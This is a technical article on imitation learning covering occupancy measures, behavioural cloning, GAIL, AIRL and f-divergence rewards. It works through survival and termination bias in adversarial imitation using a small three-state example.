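# Imitation learning by off-policy distribution matching, and reward bias in adversarial imitation

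## Imitation, occupancy measures and the problem of few demonstrations

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns a task from recordings of an expert performing it. The expert may be a person driving a car or a previously trained controller. The recordings show what action the expert took in each situation but contain no score. Imitation learning suits tasks that are easier to demonstrate than to specify, such as grasping an object with a robot hand.

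The simplest method, behavioural cloning, treats the recordings as labelled examples and trains a predictor of the expert's action. Distribution matching instead trains the agent so that, when it acts on its own, it reaches the same situations and takes the same actions about as often as the expert did. Adversarial methods do this by training a classifier to tell the agent's behaviour from the expert's and rewarding the agent when the classifier mistakes its behaviour for the expert's. They can learn from a handful of demonstrations, but they need a great deal of practice in the environment, and the rewards they generate can make an agent drag out a task or cut it short, regardless of what the expert did. Much of the research since 2018 has tried to remove these two defects.

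### The decision process

The usual model of such tasks is the Markov decision process. At step t the environment is in a state s_t and the agent takes an action a_t. The environment returns a reward r(s_t, a_t) and moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′|s, a), which depends only on the current state and action. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the discounted sum of rewards, r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, interprets 1 − γ as the probability that the process stops at each step. Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return. In imitation learning, the process is the same, but the learner isn't given the reward.

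The running example is a task from *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) that is small enough to work out by hand. It has two ordinary states, s1 and s2, and a goal. The agent can only go from s1 to s2, but from s2 it can go to the goal or back to s1. The expert goes s1, s2, goal. A second agent, the looper, goes s1, s2, s1, s2, goal. γ is 0.9 here to keep the arithmetic short.

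Suppose the task has a hidden reward of 1 for entering the goal and 0 otherwise. The expert's return is then 0.9 and the looper's is 0.9³ = 0.729. The Q-function, Q^π(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards. It obeys the Bellman equation, which ties the value of one step to the value of the next:

Q^π(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[Q^π(s′, a′)], with s′ drawn from P(·|s, a) and a′ from π(·|s′).

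For the expert, going from s2 to the goal has value 1, so going from s1 to s2 has value 0.9, and going back from s2 to s1 has value 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

The formulas are simplest for processes that run forever, but real episodes end. The standard solution is to add an absorbing state, an artificial state that the agent enters when the episode ends and never leaves. Its reward is zero by convention. In the example, the agent is in the absorbing state from the moment it reaches the goal.

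An on-policy method learns only from data produced by the current policy and must discard it once the policy changes. An off-policy method can also learn from data produced by other policies, including the agent's own earlier versions. It usually stores past transitions in a replay buffer and samples from them, so each transition can be used in many updates. Nachum and Dai (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning via Fenchel-Rockafellar Duality*, distinguish off-policy methods, which may keep collecting new experience during training, from offline methods, which have only a fixed dataset.

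### What a policy visits

The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted distribution of the state-action pairs it visits:

d^π(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ_{t≥0} γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a | π).

At each step, the probabilities of all pairs sum to one. The weights γ^t sum to 1/(1 − γ), which the factor 1 − γ cancels, so the occupancy measure is a probability distribution. In Murphy's reading of γ, it is the distribution of the last pair the agent visits before the process stops. Some papers omit this factor, so their measure sums to 1/(1 − γ), or 10 in the example.

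The expert takes its first action at t = 0, with weight 0.1, and its second at t = 1, with weight 0.09. The absorbing state gets the remaining 0.81, from t = 2 onward. The looper goes from s1 to s2 at t = 0 and t = 2, so that transition has weight 0.1 × (1 + 0.81) = 0.181.

| State and action | Expert | Looper |
|---|---|---|
| s1, go to s2 | 0.1 | 0.181 |
| s2, back to s1 | 0 | 0.09 |
| s2, go to goal | 0.09 | 0.0729 |
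| Absorbing state | 0.81 | 0.6561 |

In both columns, most of the weight is on the absorbing state, in which nothing happens. A method that omits this state therefore discards 81% of the expert's distribution, along with the information that the expert finishes early.

Not every table of numbers that sums to one is an occupancy measure. The visits to a state have to come from somewhere, and this gives the flow condition, which holds for every state s:

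Σ_a d(s, a) = (1 − γ) p_0(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} P(s|s′, a′) d(s′, a′),

where p_0 is the distribution of starting states. The left side is the total weight on s. The right side adds the weight from episodes that start in s to the discounted weight that flows in from other pairs. For the looper at s1 it reads 0.181 = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.09. Nachum and Dai describe the condition as conservation of flow, with probability mass as the thing that flows.

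Any non-negative d that satisfies the flow condition is the occupancy measure of the policy π(a|s) = d(s, a) / Σ_{a′} d(s, a′). *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) builds its method on this correspondence, which it takes from earlier work. A policy that matches the expert's occupancies therefore matches the expert's policy, at least in the states the expert visits. In a state that a policy never visits, the formula gives 0/0, so the occupancies don't determine what the policy does there.

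The looper shows a limit of the correspondence. It acts differently on its two visits to s2, so it uses memory, which a policy of the form π(a|s) lacks. The division gives the only memoryless policy with the same occupancies. At s2, this policy goes back with probability 0.09/0.1629, or about 0.55, so it sometimes walks straight to the goal and sometimes loops several times. It takes about 4.5 steps on average, while the looper always takes four. Occupancies determine how often each state-action pair comes up after discounting, but not the distribution of episode lengths.

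Occupancies do determine the expected return under any reward, since it equals Σ d^π(s, a) r(s, a) / (1 − γ). With the hidden reward above, this is 0.09/0.1 = 0.9 for the expert and 0.0729/0.1 = 0.729 for the looper, as before. An imitator whose occupancies equal the expert's therefore has the same expected return, even if the reward is unknown.

### Behavioural cloning and its errors

Behavioural cloning fits the policy to the demonstrated pairs by supervised learning, usually by minimising the negative log-likelihood −(1/N) Σ_k log π(a_k|s_k) over N pairs. It needs no access to the environment. However, the training states come from the expert's distribution, while the states the policy visits later depend on its own actions. One mistake can put it in a state that no demonstration covers, where it is more likely to make another.

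Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, turned this into a bound. Suppose the clone errs with probability ε per step on the expert's states, in a task of T steps that each have a cost of at most 1. The first mistake can come at any of the T steps, with probability about ε at each, and can spoil up to T steps after it, so the extra cost is at most T²ε. With T = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, the bound allows a mistake on every step. If errors did not compound, the clone would make one mistake on average over the whole task. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that the bound is tight, meaning that on some problems a clone does incur this much extra cost.

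How much a clone loses in practice depends on the consequences of its mistakes. In the three-state task, a clone that wrongly turns back at s2 lands in s1, a state the demonstration covers, and loses two steps. Ross and colleagues show that if a single wrong action loses at most u when an expert takes over afterwards, a policy with error ε on its own states loses at most uTε. Their algorithm DAgger aims for low error on those states by running the current policy, asking the expert to label the states it reached, adding them to the dataset and retraining. This works well if the expert is on call, but it isn't possible with only a fixed set of recordings.

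*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that the quadratic growth is partly an artefact of older analyses. If the learner uses the log-likelihood loss, the expert is deterministic, and the learner's policy class contains the expert's policy and shares parameters across time steps, the reward lost grows only linearly with the horizon, and not at all when the total reward has a fixed range. In the paper's experiments, clones of a simulated walking robot and of an Atari player did no worse on longer tasks. The condition on the policy class seems to matter a good deal. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) reports that cloning depended strongly on the horizon in its experiments, and attributes this more to policy classes that cannot represent the expert than to a shortage of data.

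Continuous actions, such as the torques of a robot's joints, are harder to imitate because a clone can match them only approximately, whereas it can match a discrete action exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, construct pairs of systems, each with its own expert, that the demonstrations are too few to tell apart. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but would imitate the expert poorly. Any smooth, deterministic policy that imitates well destabilises one of the two, and its error then grows exponentially with the horizon. The result covers every algorithm that learns from expert data alone, whatever its loss function. It does not cover more complex policies, and in the paper's simulations, policies that commit to several actions at a time avoided the worst of this error growth. *Why Does Action Chunking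 Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves a similar benefit for such chunks of actions, and finds the same benefit in a policy that acts on delayed observations.

These are worst cases, and a common benchmark need not resemble them even when it has continuous actions, as the walking robot of Foster and colleagues shows. Still, an engineer cannot tell from a low error on the demonstrations alone how the clone will behave once it runs. A learner that can practise in the environment can observe the results of its own actions there.

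### From rewards to occupancies

Inverse reinforcement learning was the older way to use such practice. It looks for a reward function under which the expert's behaviour is optimal, then trains a policy on that reward. Because the reward is totalled over whole trajectories, training encourages a policy that strays to return. However, many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes every policy optimal, including the expert's. Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Observation*, distinguish this ambiguity from a second one, that several policies can explain the same demonstrations. The maximum-entropy approach resolves the second by choosing the most random policy consistent with the data. Many inverse reinforcement learning algorithms are also slow, because they solve a full reinforcement learning problem each time they adjust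 the reward.

Ho and Ermon showed that if the reward function is unrestricted, this procedure produces the policy whose occupancy measure equals the expert's. Inverse reinforcement learning is the dual of an occupancy-matching problem that requires d^π(s, a) = d^E(s, a) for every state-action pair, and the reward values are the Lagrange multipliers for these constraints. A learner that only needs to imitate the expert can therefore match the occupancies directly.

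To do so it needs a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The most common choice is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

D_KL(p‖q) = Σ_x p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)),

which is zero when p and q are equal and positive otherwise. Distribution matching then means choosing π to minimise D_KL(d^π‖d^E), the form that Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson (2019), in *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching*, adopt, or some other divergence between the two.

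The divergence depends on the order of its arguments. In the example, it is about 0.13 with the expert first but infinite with the looper first, because the looper puts weight 0.09 on a pair that the expert gives no weight. It is also infinite when the first argument is any other policy that turns back at s2, however rarely.

Exact matching is too strict to be practical when demonstrations are few. In a large environment, a small sample contains almost none of the state-action pairs the expert might visit, so the empirical d^E is zero nearly everywhere. Ho and Ermon observe that exact matching would forbid the learner from entering any state missing from the demonstrations, and they replace the exact constraint with a smooth penalty. In practice, the smoothing comes from a neural network, which treats pairs near the demonstrated ones as similar to them.

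With so little data, matching has an advantage over cloning because of the flow condition. Suppose the recording of the three-state task had lost its first step and kept only the move from s2 to the goal. A clone would have no example for s1. A matching learner would still have to put weight on s2, and since the environment allows it to reach s2 only through s1, it would have to learn the missing move. Benchmarks create such gaps on purpose. Following Ho and Ermon, the *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* experiments keep only every twentieth step of each expert trajectory. Kostrikov and colleagues say they do this to make the task harder, because cloning is competitive with Ho and Ermon's adversarial method, GAIL, on full trajectories. The advantage of matching in these tests therefore applies to sparse recordings and may not carry over to complete ones.

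The expert's occupancies come from the recordings, but the learner has to act in the environment to estimate its own, and these change with every policy update. On most tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, GAIL could learn from as few as 200 demonstrated transitions, taken from four trajectories, but according to the same paper, it could need as many as 25 million steps in the environment.

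## How adversarial imitation turns a classifier into a reward

GAIL can compare the two occupancy measures without computing either, because its classifier, the discriminator, needs only samples of state-action pairs from the learner and the expert. The idea comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train an image generator until a classifier cannot distinguish the generated images from real ones.

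### One iteration of GAIL

Ho and Ermon repeat four steps:

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record the state-action pairs it visits.
2. Adjust the discriminator D(s, a) by a gradient step, so that its output rises on the expert's pairs and falls on the learner's.
3. Give each recorded pair the reward −log(1 − D(s, a)), which is large when the discriminator attributes the pair to the expert.
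4. Improve the policy by reinforcement learning on these rewards, then discard the recorded pairs.

For the last step they use trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), an on-policy method that limits how far one update can move the policy, so that a noisy gradient does little damage. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) describes step 2 as estimating a density ratio and step 3 as assigning a reward to that ratio. A designer can change either step without changing the other.

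### What the discriminator estimates

Suppose the discriminator sees equal numbers of expert and learner pairs. Its training then maximises

Σ d^E(s, a) log D(s, a) + Σ d^π(s, a) log(1 − D(s, a)).

If D can take any value at each pair, each pair is a separate problem. Setting the derivative d^E/D − d^π/(1 − D) to zero gives the optimal discriminator

D*(s, a) = d^E(s, a) / (d^E(s, a) + d^π(s, a)).

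The odds D*/(1 − D*) are therefore d^E/d^π, and the log-odds are

ℓ(s, a) = log D* − log(1 − D*) = log(d^E(s, a) / d^π(s, a)).

A neural classifier computes the log-odds, or logit, before converting it to a probability, so obtaining the log-ratio takes no extra computation. Arenz and Neumann (2020), in *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods*, point out that unequal numbers of expert and learner pairs would only add a constant to ℓ. They also note that the ratio is easier to estimate than the two densities, since the densities determine the ratio but can't be recovered from it.

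In the three-state task, with the looper as the learner, the move from s2 to the goal has D* = 0.55 and ℓ = 0.21. The move from s1 to s2 has D* = 0.36 and ℓ = −0.59, because the looper makes it more often than the expert does. Turning back at s2 has D* = 0 and ℓ = −∞, because the expert never does it. Real implementations avoid infinite values. For example, *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) clips the logit to between −10 and 10.

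### Why the log-ratio works as a reward

Take ℓ itself as the reward. By the formula for the return in terms of occupancies, the policy's expected return is

(1/(1 − γ)) Σ d^π log(d^E/d^π) = −D_KL(d^π‖d^E) / (1 − γ).

Maximising the return therefore minimises the KL divergence from the learner's occupancies to the expert's.

The reward contains d^π, so it should change whenever the policy changes, but reinforcement learning treats it as fixed. This makes no difference for a small step, because differentiating the log-ratio adds only the term −Σ ∇d^π to the gradient, which is zero since occupancies always sum to one. Over a large step, the two objectives differ. With the reward fixed, the best policy would spend as much time as it could on the pairs with the highest ratio and would visit them more often than the expert does. Arenz and Neumann therefore say that adversarial methods have convergence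 guarantees only for small policy updates.

### Ho and Ermon's derivation

Ho and Ermon arrived at GAIL from inverse reinforcement learning. They work with a cost c(s, a), which is a negative reward. The maximum-entropy version looks for a cost that is low for the expert and high for other policies, with a bonus H(π) for the randomness of a policy's actions. They add a convex penalty ψ(c) on the cost function. Up to constant factors, the problem is

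max_c min_π { Σ (d^π − d^E) c − H(π) − ψ(c) }.

The objective is convex in the occupancies and concave in the cost, so the maximum and the minimum can trade places. The policy that reinforcement learning would find on the recovered cost therefore solves

min_π { ψ*(d^π − d^E) − H(π) }, where ψ*(x) = max_c { Σ x c − ψ(c) }.

The function ψ*, the convex conjugate of ψ, measures how far apart the occupancies are, so choosing a penalty ψ means choosing a divergence. A constant ψ requires an exact match. A penalty that permits only costs that are weighted sums of a few hand-made features gives older apprenticeship-learning methods, which scale to large problems but can fail to imitate the expert if no permitted cost explains the expert's behavior.

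Ho and Ermon wanted a penalty that permits a rich class of costs and still gives a tractable problem. Theirs allows any cost that is negative everywhere and charges

ψ(c) = Σ d^E g(c), with g(c) = −c − log(1 − e^c).

Any negative cost has the form c = log(1 − D) for some D between 0 and 1, and then g(c) = −log(1 − D) − log D. After substitution, the terms in d^E log(1 − D) cancel, which leaves

ψ*(d^π − d^E) = max_D { Σ d^E log D + Σ d^π log(1 − D) }.

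This is the discriminator's training objective. At D* its value is the Jensen-Shannon divergence less the constant 2 log 2, where

D_JS(d^π, d^E) = D_KL(d^π‖m) + D_KL(d^E‖m), with m = (d^π + d^E)/2.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence thus comes from the penalty, which reproduces a classifier's usual logistic loss. Maximum entropy alone does not imply this divergence. Ho and Ermon prove that other decreasing convex losses lead to other divergences in the same way. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is symmetric and never exceeds 2 log 2, or about 1.39. Between the expert and the looper it is about 0.08, whereas D_KL(d^π‖d^E) is infinite.

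The requirement that costs be negative also makes every GAIL reward positive, which affects how long episodes last.

### Other rewards from the same discriminator

Replacing the formula in step 3 gives a different algorithm with the same discriminator. The table lists the four common formulas, with their values at three log-ratios. The learner visits a pair about seven times as often as the expert at ℓ = −2, equally often at ℓ = 0, and about a seventh as often at ℓ = 2.

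| Reward | ℓ = −2 | ℓ = 0 | ℓ = 2 | Range | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.13 | 0.69 | 2.13 | above 0 | D_JS(d^π, d^E) |
| log D | −2.13 | −0.69 | −0.13 | below 0 | D_KL(m‖d^E) |
| log D − log(1 − D) = ℓ | −2 | 0 | 2 | unbounded | D_KL(d^π‖d^E) |
| FAIRL: −ℓe^ℓ | 0.27 | 0 | −14.8 | at most 0.37 | D_KL(d^E‖d^π) |

The first reward is nearly flat for pairs the learner visits too often and rises almost linearly for pairs it visits too rarely. The second is steep for the over-visited pairs and nearly flat for the under-visited ones. The log-ratio reward is their sum and has the same slope everywhere. The FAIRL reward, which Ghasemipour and colleagues introduced, peaks at ℓ = −1 and then falls steeply.

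The divergence for log D comes from research on image generators. *Non-saturating GAN training as divergence minimization* (2020) shows that the corresponding GAN loss approximately minimises this "softened" form of the reverse KL divergence. *Probability Functional Descent* (2019) adds the two standard GAN losses and obtains the log-ratio and the reverse KL itself.

All four correspondences assume that episodes have equal length. An episode's total reward is its length T times the average reward over the pairs visited, so when T is fixed, the policy affects only the average. If T can vary, a policy can also raise its total reward by changing T.

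Papers use the label "GAIL reward" for two different rewards. Ho and Ermon let D be the probability that a pair came from the learner and use log D as a cost. In the convention used here, where D is the probability that the pair came from the expert, this cost corresponds to the reward −log(1 − D). *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) uses the label for this reward, as do Chirra and colleagues. Ghasemipour and colleagues use it for log D instead, as does *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (Arulkumaran and Lillrank, 2021). As a result, Ghasemipour and colleagues describe GAIL as only discouraging over-visited pairs, while Chirra and colleagues describe it as only rewarding under-visited ones.

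### One family of divergences

The divergences in the table belong to a single family, the f-divergences. With u = d^E/d^π, they have the form

D_f(d^E‖d^π) = Σ d^π f(u),

where f is convex and f(1) = 0. For a small policy step, the reward u f′(u) − f(u) decreases the divergence. Choosing f(u) = −log u, for instance, gives log u − 1, which is the log-ratio reward up to a constant. Ghasemipour and colleagues call the general method f-MAX.

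"A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods" makes an exception for the forward KL divergence, D_KL(d^E‖d^π). Here f(u) = u log u, and the reward is u = d^E/d^π. Its average over the learner's pairs is Σ d^π (d^E/d^π) = 1 for every policy, so the paper concludes that it carries no training signal. The paper's FAIRL reward, −u log u, has the average −D_KL(d^E‖d^π), so maximizing it minimizes the forward KL divergence.

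The small-step argument leads to the opposite conclusion. With the reward frozen, u gives exactly the gradient that decreases the forward KL, even though its average is always 1 when recomputed for each new policy. The FAIRL reward has the right average but a different gradient. It falls as u rises above 1/e, so it penalises the pairs that the learner visits too rarely. Ghasemipour and colleagues interpret this shape as making the learner cover the expert's distribution from the outside inwards. Near a perfect match, however, a small step on the frozen reward increases the divergence.

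FAIRL has had mixed results in experiments. Ghasemipour and colleagues tested it on four simulated robots with 4, 16 and 32 subsampled demonstrations, and it did about as well as the log-ratio reward but was harder to tune. Orsini and colleagues, who trained more than 500,000 agents, found FAIRL much worse than the other three rewards in their first round of experiments and dropped it. They suspect the exponential term caused the poor results, since clipping large rewards helped considerably.

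Ghasemipour and colleagues built FAIRL to find out why adversarial methods beat behavioural cloning. The forward KL splits into two parts:

D_KL(d^E‖d^π) = D_KL(d^E(s)‖d^π(s)) + E_{s∼d^E} [D_KL(π^E(·|s)‖π(·|s))].

Cloning minimises the second part, the mismatch in actions on the expert's states, and ignores the first, the mismatch in states. An algorithm that minimises the whole sum therefore differs from cloning only in also matching states. On the simulated HalfCheetah with four demonstrations, cloning scored −62, FAIRL 7,924 and the log-ratio reward 8,043. They conclude that matching states accounts for most of the advantage over cloning, and the direction of the KL for little. The conclusion is plausible, but the gradient problem makes FAIRL a less clean test of the forward KL than they intended.

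The direction of the KL divergence may matter more when the expert has several ways of doing a task. If half the demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a learner that averages them hits the obstacle. Ke, Choudhury and colleagues argue in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019) that cloning and GAIL often interpolate between such modes, and that the reverse KL, D_KL(d^π‖d^E), lets the learner settle on one. Ghasemipour and colleagues say their benchmarks could not test this because the benchmarks had no experts with several modes.

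Orsini and colleagues compared rewards on two robot-hand tasks for which they had demonstrations from both humans and trained controllers. The log-ratio reward worked best with the controllers' demonstrations, and −log(1 − D) worked best with the human ones. A learner may be unable to reproduce a person's timing exactly, and they suspect that a bounded divergence helps because it puts a finite penalty on each mismatch.

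Chirra and colleagues did without a divergence altogether. They had a language model propose 200 reward formulas for a simplified Space Invaders game and scored each by how closely the trained policy matched the expert. The winner was

r = ½ sigmoid(ℓ)(tanh(ℓ) + 1),

an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. It increased the normalised return by 12.5% over −log(1 − D) on that game and also did well on games and simulated robots outside the search. In training, most log-ratios lay between −1 and 0, with a tail near −2 that they associate with random behaviour. The new reward is almost zero in that tail, while −log(1 − D) still pays 0.13. The formula corresponds to no f-divergence, so it lacks the guarantees of the others.

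### AIRL and rewards that outlast training

GAIL leaves no useful reward behind. When the learner matches the expert, D is ½ everywhere, and so every pair earns the same amount. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a reward that could train a new policy after the environment had changed. Their method, AIRL, uses the log-ratio reward and builds the policy's own action probabilities into the discriminator:

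D(s, a, s′) = exp f(s, a, s′) / (exp f(s, a, s′) + π(a|s)).

The discriminator learns only f, since the program can compute π(a|s). The log-ratio reward becomes f(s, a, s′) − log π(a|s), so the policy in effect maximises f plus an entropy bonus. At the optimum D is still ½, but this requires exp f = π^E(a|s), so f keeps information about the expert that GAIL's discriminator loses.

This information is at first too specific to the original environment. The logarithm of the expert's policy is its advantage function, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state, in that environment. Fu and colleagues give an example with a start state S from which action a leads to state A and action b to state B. The true reward is positive for leaving A and negative for leaving B. A learned reward could instead be positive for a and negative for b, and the best policy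 would be the same. If the environment then changes so that a leads to B, an agent trained on the learned reward will still take a and end up in the wrong state.

This is a case of reward shaping. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to a reward, for any function Φ of the state, leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so demonstrations in one environment can't reveal whether such a term is present. AIRL gives the term a network of its own:

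f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The hope is that h absorbs the shaping and g keeps the reward. Fu and colleagues prove that g equals the true reward up to a constant, and h the optimal value function up to a constant, under several conditions:

- The true reward depends only on the state, and so does g.
- The environment is deterministic.
- Its states are all linked, where two states are linked if some state can lead to either in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them.
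- Training reaches the optimum.

In one test, two legs of a simulated four-legged robot were disabled after the reward was learned. A new policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward scored 130, compared with −59 for the policy GAIL had learned before the change and 316 for a policy trained on the true reward. But restricting the reward to states hurts performance when nothing changes. On the ordinary HalfCheetah task, the restriction lowered AIRL's score from 1,840 to 892. On tasks that did not require transfer, AIRL without the restriction performed about as well as GAIL.

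Arenz and Neumann object to the original justification of AIRL. A standard adversarial method holds the discriminator fixed while it updates the policy, but AIRL's discriminator contains the policy and changes with it. Fu and colleagues relate its training to maximum-likelihood inverse reinforcement learning, and Arenz and Neumann show that the two gradients agree only once the learner has matched the expert. They offer a different justification. If the discriminator is optimal for the old policy, then f = ℓ + log π_old, and the reward for a new policy is

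ℓ + log π_old(a|s) − log π(a|s).

This objective is the old log-ratio with a penalty for moving away from the old policy. Improving it provably reduces D_KL(d^π‖d^E) even for large updates, a stronger guarantee than GAIL has.

The extra structure seems to help little for plain imitation. Orsini and colleagues found that the shaping term hardly affected performance and that the π(a|s) term significantly hurt it, mainly with an off-policy algorithm. Many later papers therefore use AIRL's reward formula with an ordinary discriminator.

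### The original GAIL experiments

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL in 2016 on nine simulated control tasks. They trained each expert with TRPO on the true reward and kept about 50 state-action pairs from each of its trajectories. The table gives the scores with the smallest set of demonstrations on six of the tasks, and the number of environment steps GAIL used in training.

| Task | Trajectories | Cloning | GAIL | Expert | Environment steps |
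|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4 | −494 | 4,516 | 4,463 | 25 million |
| Hopper | 4 | 51 | 3,614 | 3,571 | 25 million |
| Walker | 4 | 32 | 4,878 | 6,717 | 25 million |
| Ant | 4 | 1,612 | 3,187 | 4,228 | 25 million |
| Humanoid | 80 | 1,397 | 10,201 | 9,575 | 75 million |
| Reacher | 4 | −11 | −67 | −4 | 10 million |

On the first four tasks, GAIL took 125,000 steps of its own in the environment for each of the 200 demonstrated transitions. On Reacher, where an arm moves its tip to a target, behavioral cloning did better than GAIL. Adding an entropy bonus raised GAIL's score only to −32.

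Ho and Ermon acknowledge that their method needed many environment steps, a number comparable to what TRPO needed to train the experts from the true reward. They suggested starting from a cloned policy to save steps. Orsini and colleagues later found that this helped little on most tasks, because the untrained discriminator and value network quickly spoiled the cloned policy. PPO, a newer on-policy algorithm, helped more. Kostrikov and colleagues report that it reduced the number of steps from 25 million to about 10 million in one comparison, which they still consider far too many for a physical robot.

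## How the sign of the reward distorts behaviour

Adversarial rewards correspond to divergences only when episodes have equal length, but in many tasks the agent's actions determine when an episode ends. A walking robot's episode ends when it falls, and a maze episode ends when the agent reaches the exit. Reward bias is the effect of the reward's form, rather than the demonstrations, on the length of such episodes. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, distinguish survival bias, in which positive rewards lead the agent to prolong its episodes, from termination bias, in which negative rewards lead it to end them early.

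### Zero reward after the end

The cause is a convention from ordinary reinforcement learning. When an episode ends, the software drops the term γE[Q^π(s′, a′)] from the Bellman equation, which is equivalent to giving a reward of zero at every later step. This does no harm if the reward was designed with the convention in mind. But in adversarial imitation the reward comes from a discriminator, and the occupancy-matching objective includes the absorbing state. With the looper as the learner, D on the absorbing state is 0.81/(0.81 + 0.6561) = 0.55, so the reward −log(1 − D) should be about 0.80 at every step after the goal, but the usual code sets it to zero. Kostrikov and colleagues found this error in both GAIL and AIRL, and *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) reports it in many implementations of imitation learning.

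A reward of zero after the end is a loss to an agent that has been earning positive rewards and a relief to one that has been paying penalties. To see the size of the effect, add a constant c to the reward of every step before the end. An episode of T steps then gains

c + γc + … + γ^(T−1) c = c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ).

If T is fixed, every policy gains the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. If T can vary, a positive c favours long episodes and a negative c favours short ones.

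Under the hidden reward of the three-state task, which is 1 for entering the goal, the expert's return is 0.9 and the looper's is 0.729. The constant c adds 1.9c to the expert's return and 3.439c to the looper's, so even a small constant, anything above 1/9, makes looping the better policy.

A reward whose values lie mostly on one side of zero implicitly contains such a constant. At a perfect match, where D is ½ everywhere, −log(1 − D) still gives a reward of 0.69 per step and log D gives −0.69, while the log-ratio and FAIRL rewards are both zero.

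### How the looper outscores the expert

Kostrikov and colleagues devised the three-state task to demonstrate survival bias. Suppose that a discriminator, trained without the absorbing state, compares the expert's steps with the looper's. It sees plain frequencies, without discounting:

| Step | Share of expert's steps | Share of looper's steps | D | −log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1, go to s2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.69 |
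| s2, back to s1 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| s2, go to goal | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 1.10 |

With γ = 0.9, the returns are

- expert: 0.69 + 0.9 × 1.10 = 1.68
- looper: 0.69 + 0 + 0.81 × 0.69 + 0.729 × 1.10 = 2.06.

An agent that never went to the goal at all would do better still, with 0.69/(1 − 0.81) = 3.65.

There is nothing wrong with the discriminator here. It pays most for the step that the looper takes too rarely and nothing for the step that the expert never takes. The looper wins because it collects the reward for going from s1 to s2 twice, and the wasted step in between costs it only a little discounting. In general, the expert comes out ahead of the looper only if

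r(s1, go to s2) < ((1 − γ²)/γ) r(s2, go to goal),

which with these rewards means a γ below about 0.73. Kostrikov and colleagues themselves use γ = 0.99 and base-10 logarithms, so their two rewards are 0.30 and 0.48. The base rescales both returns equally and doesn't affect the comparison, but the higher γ makes the problem worse. At 0.99, the step to the goal would have to pay about 50 times as much as the step from s1 to s2, and it pays 1.6 times as much.

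Training the discriminator further doesn't remove the problem. If the agent loops forever, it never takes the step to the goal, so D for that step rises towards 1 and its reward grows until finishing gives a higher return than looping. But the agent has no reason to stay with the expert's policy after reaching it. At a perfect match, each of the expert's two steps earns a reward of 0.69, for a return of 1.32. If turning back still earns nothing, looping would give a return of 1.76. Training may therefore swing between finishing and looping.

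The case of equal payments is the one that Jena and colleagues analyse, for an expert path of any length p. They assume an ideal discriminator that pays R for the expert's action in each state and 0 for any other action. Their looping agent follows the expert for p − 1 steps and then alternates forever between a wrong action and an expert action. Up to that point, the two trajectories earn the same. From there, the expert earns R for its last step, while the looper earns

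γR + γ³R + γ⁵R + … = γR/(1 − γ²).

Looping gives the higher return when γ/(1 − γ²) > 1, or γ² + γ > 1, which holds for every γ above (√5 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.618. This threshold does not depend on p or R. Discount factors used in practice are far above it. Orsini and colleagues found that values from 0.97 to 0.99 worked well on all their tasks.

The argument assumes that one wrong step is enough to make another rewarded step possible, which real tasks may not allow. But if each rewarded step requires m unrewarded ones, looping still gives the higher return when γ^m + γ^(m+1) > 1. At γ = 0.99, this holds for every m up to 68.

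In tasks with continuous actions, an agent may not need a loop, since it can make tiny movements near the states the expert visited. Kostrikov and colleagues tested two tasks in which a simulated robot arm had to reach a block, or push one block against another, in as few steps as possible. They used 600 demonstrations from people in virtual reality and did not subsample them. With the reward −log(1 − D) and the usual zero reward after the episode ended, the agent failed completely.

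### Negative rewards and early exits

The reward log D is always negative, so each step lowers the return. In the three-state task this gives the right answer, because the expert already takes the shortest way out. Its two steps give a total reward of −1.06, and any detour gives a lower total.

A negative reward can lead the learner to end the episode early if the task has a quicker exit than the expert's. Suppose the learner matches the expert, so that each step gives a reward of −0.69, but it can also end the episode at once by walking off a ledge, which the expert never does. If the code clips the logit at −10, as Ghasemipour and colleagues do, walking off the ledge gives a single reward of −10. With γ = 0.99, sixteen more steps along the expert's path give a discounted total of −10.3. An agent with at least sixteen steps to go therefore gets a higher return by walking off the ledge.

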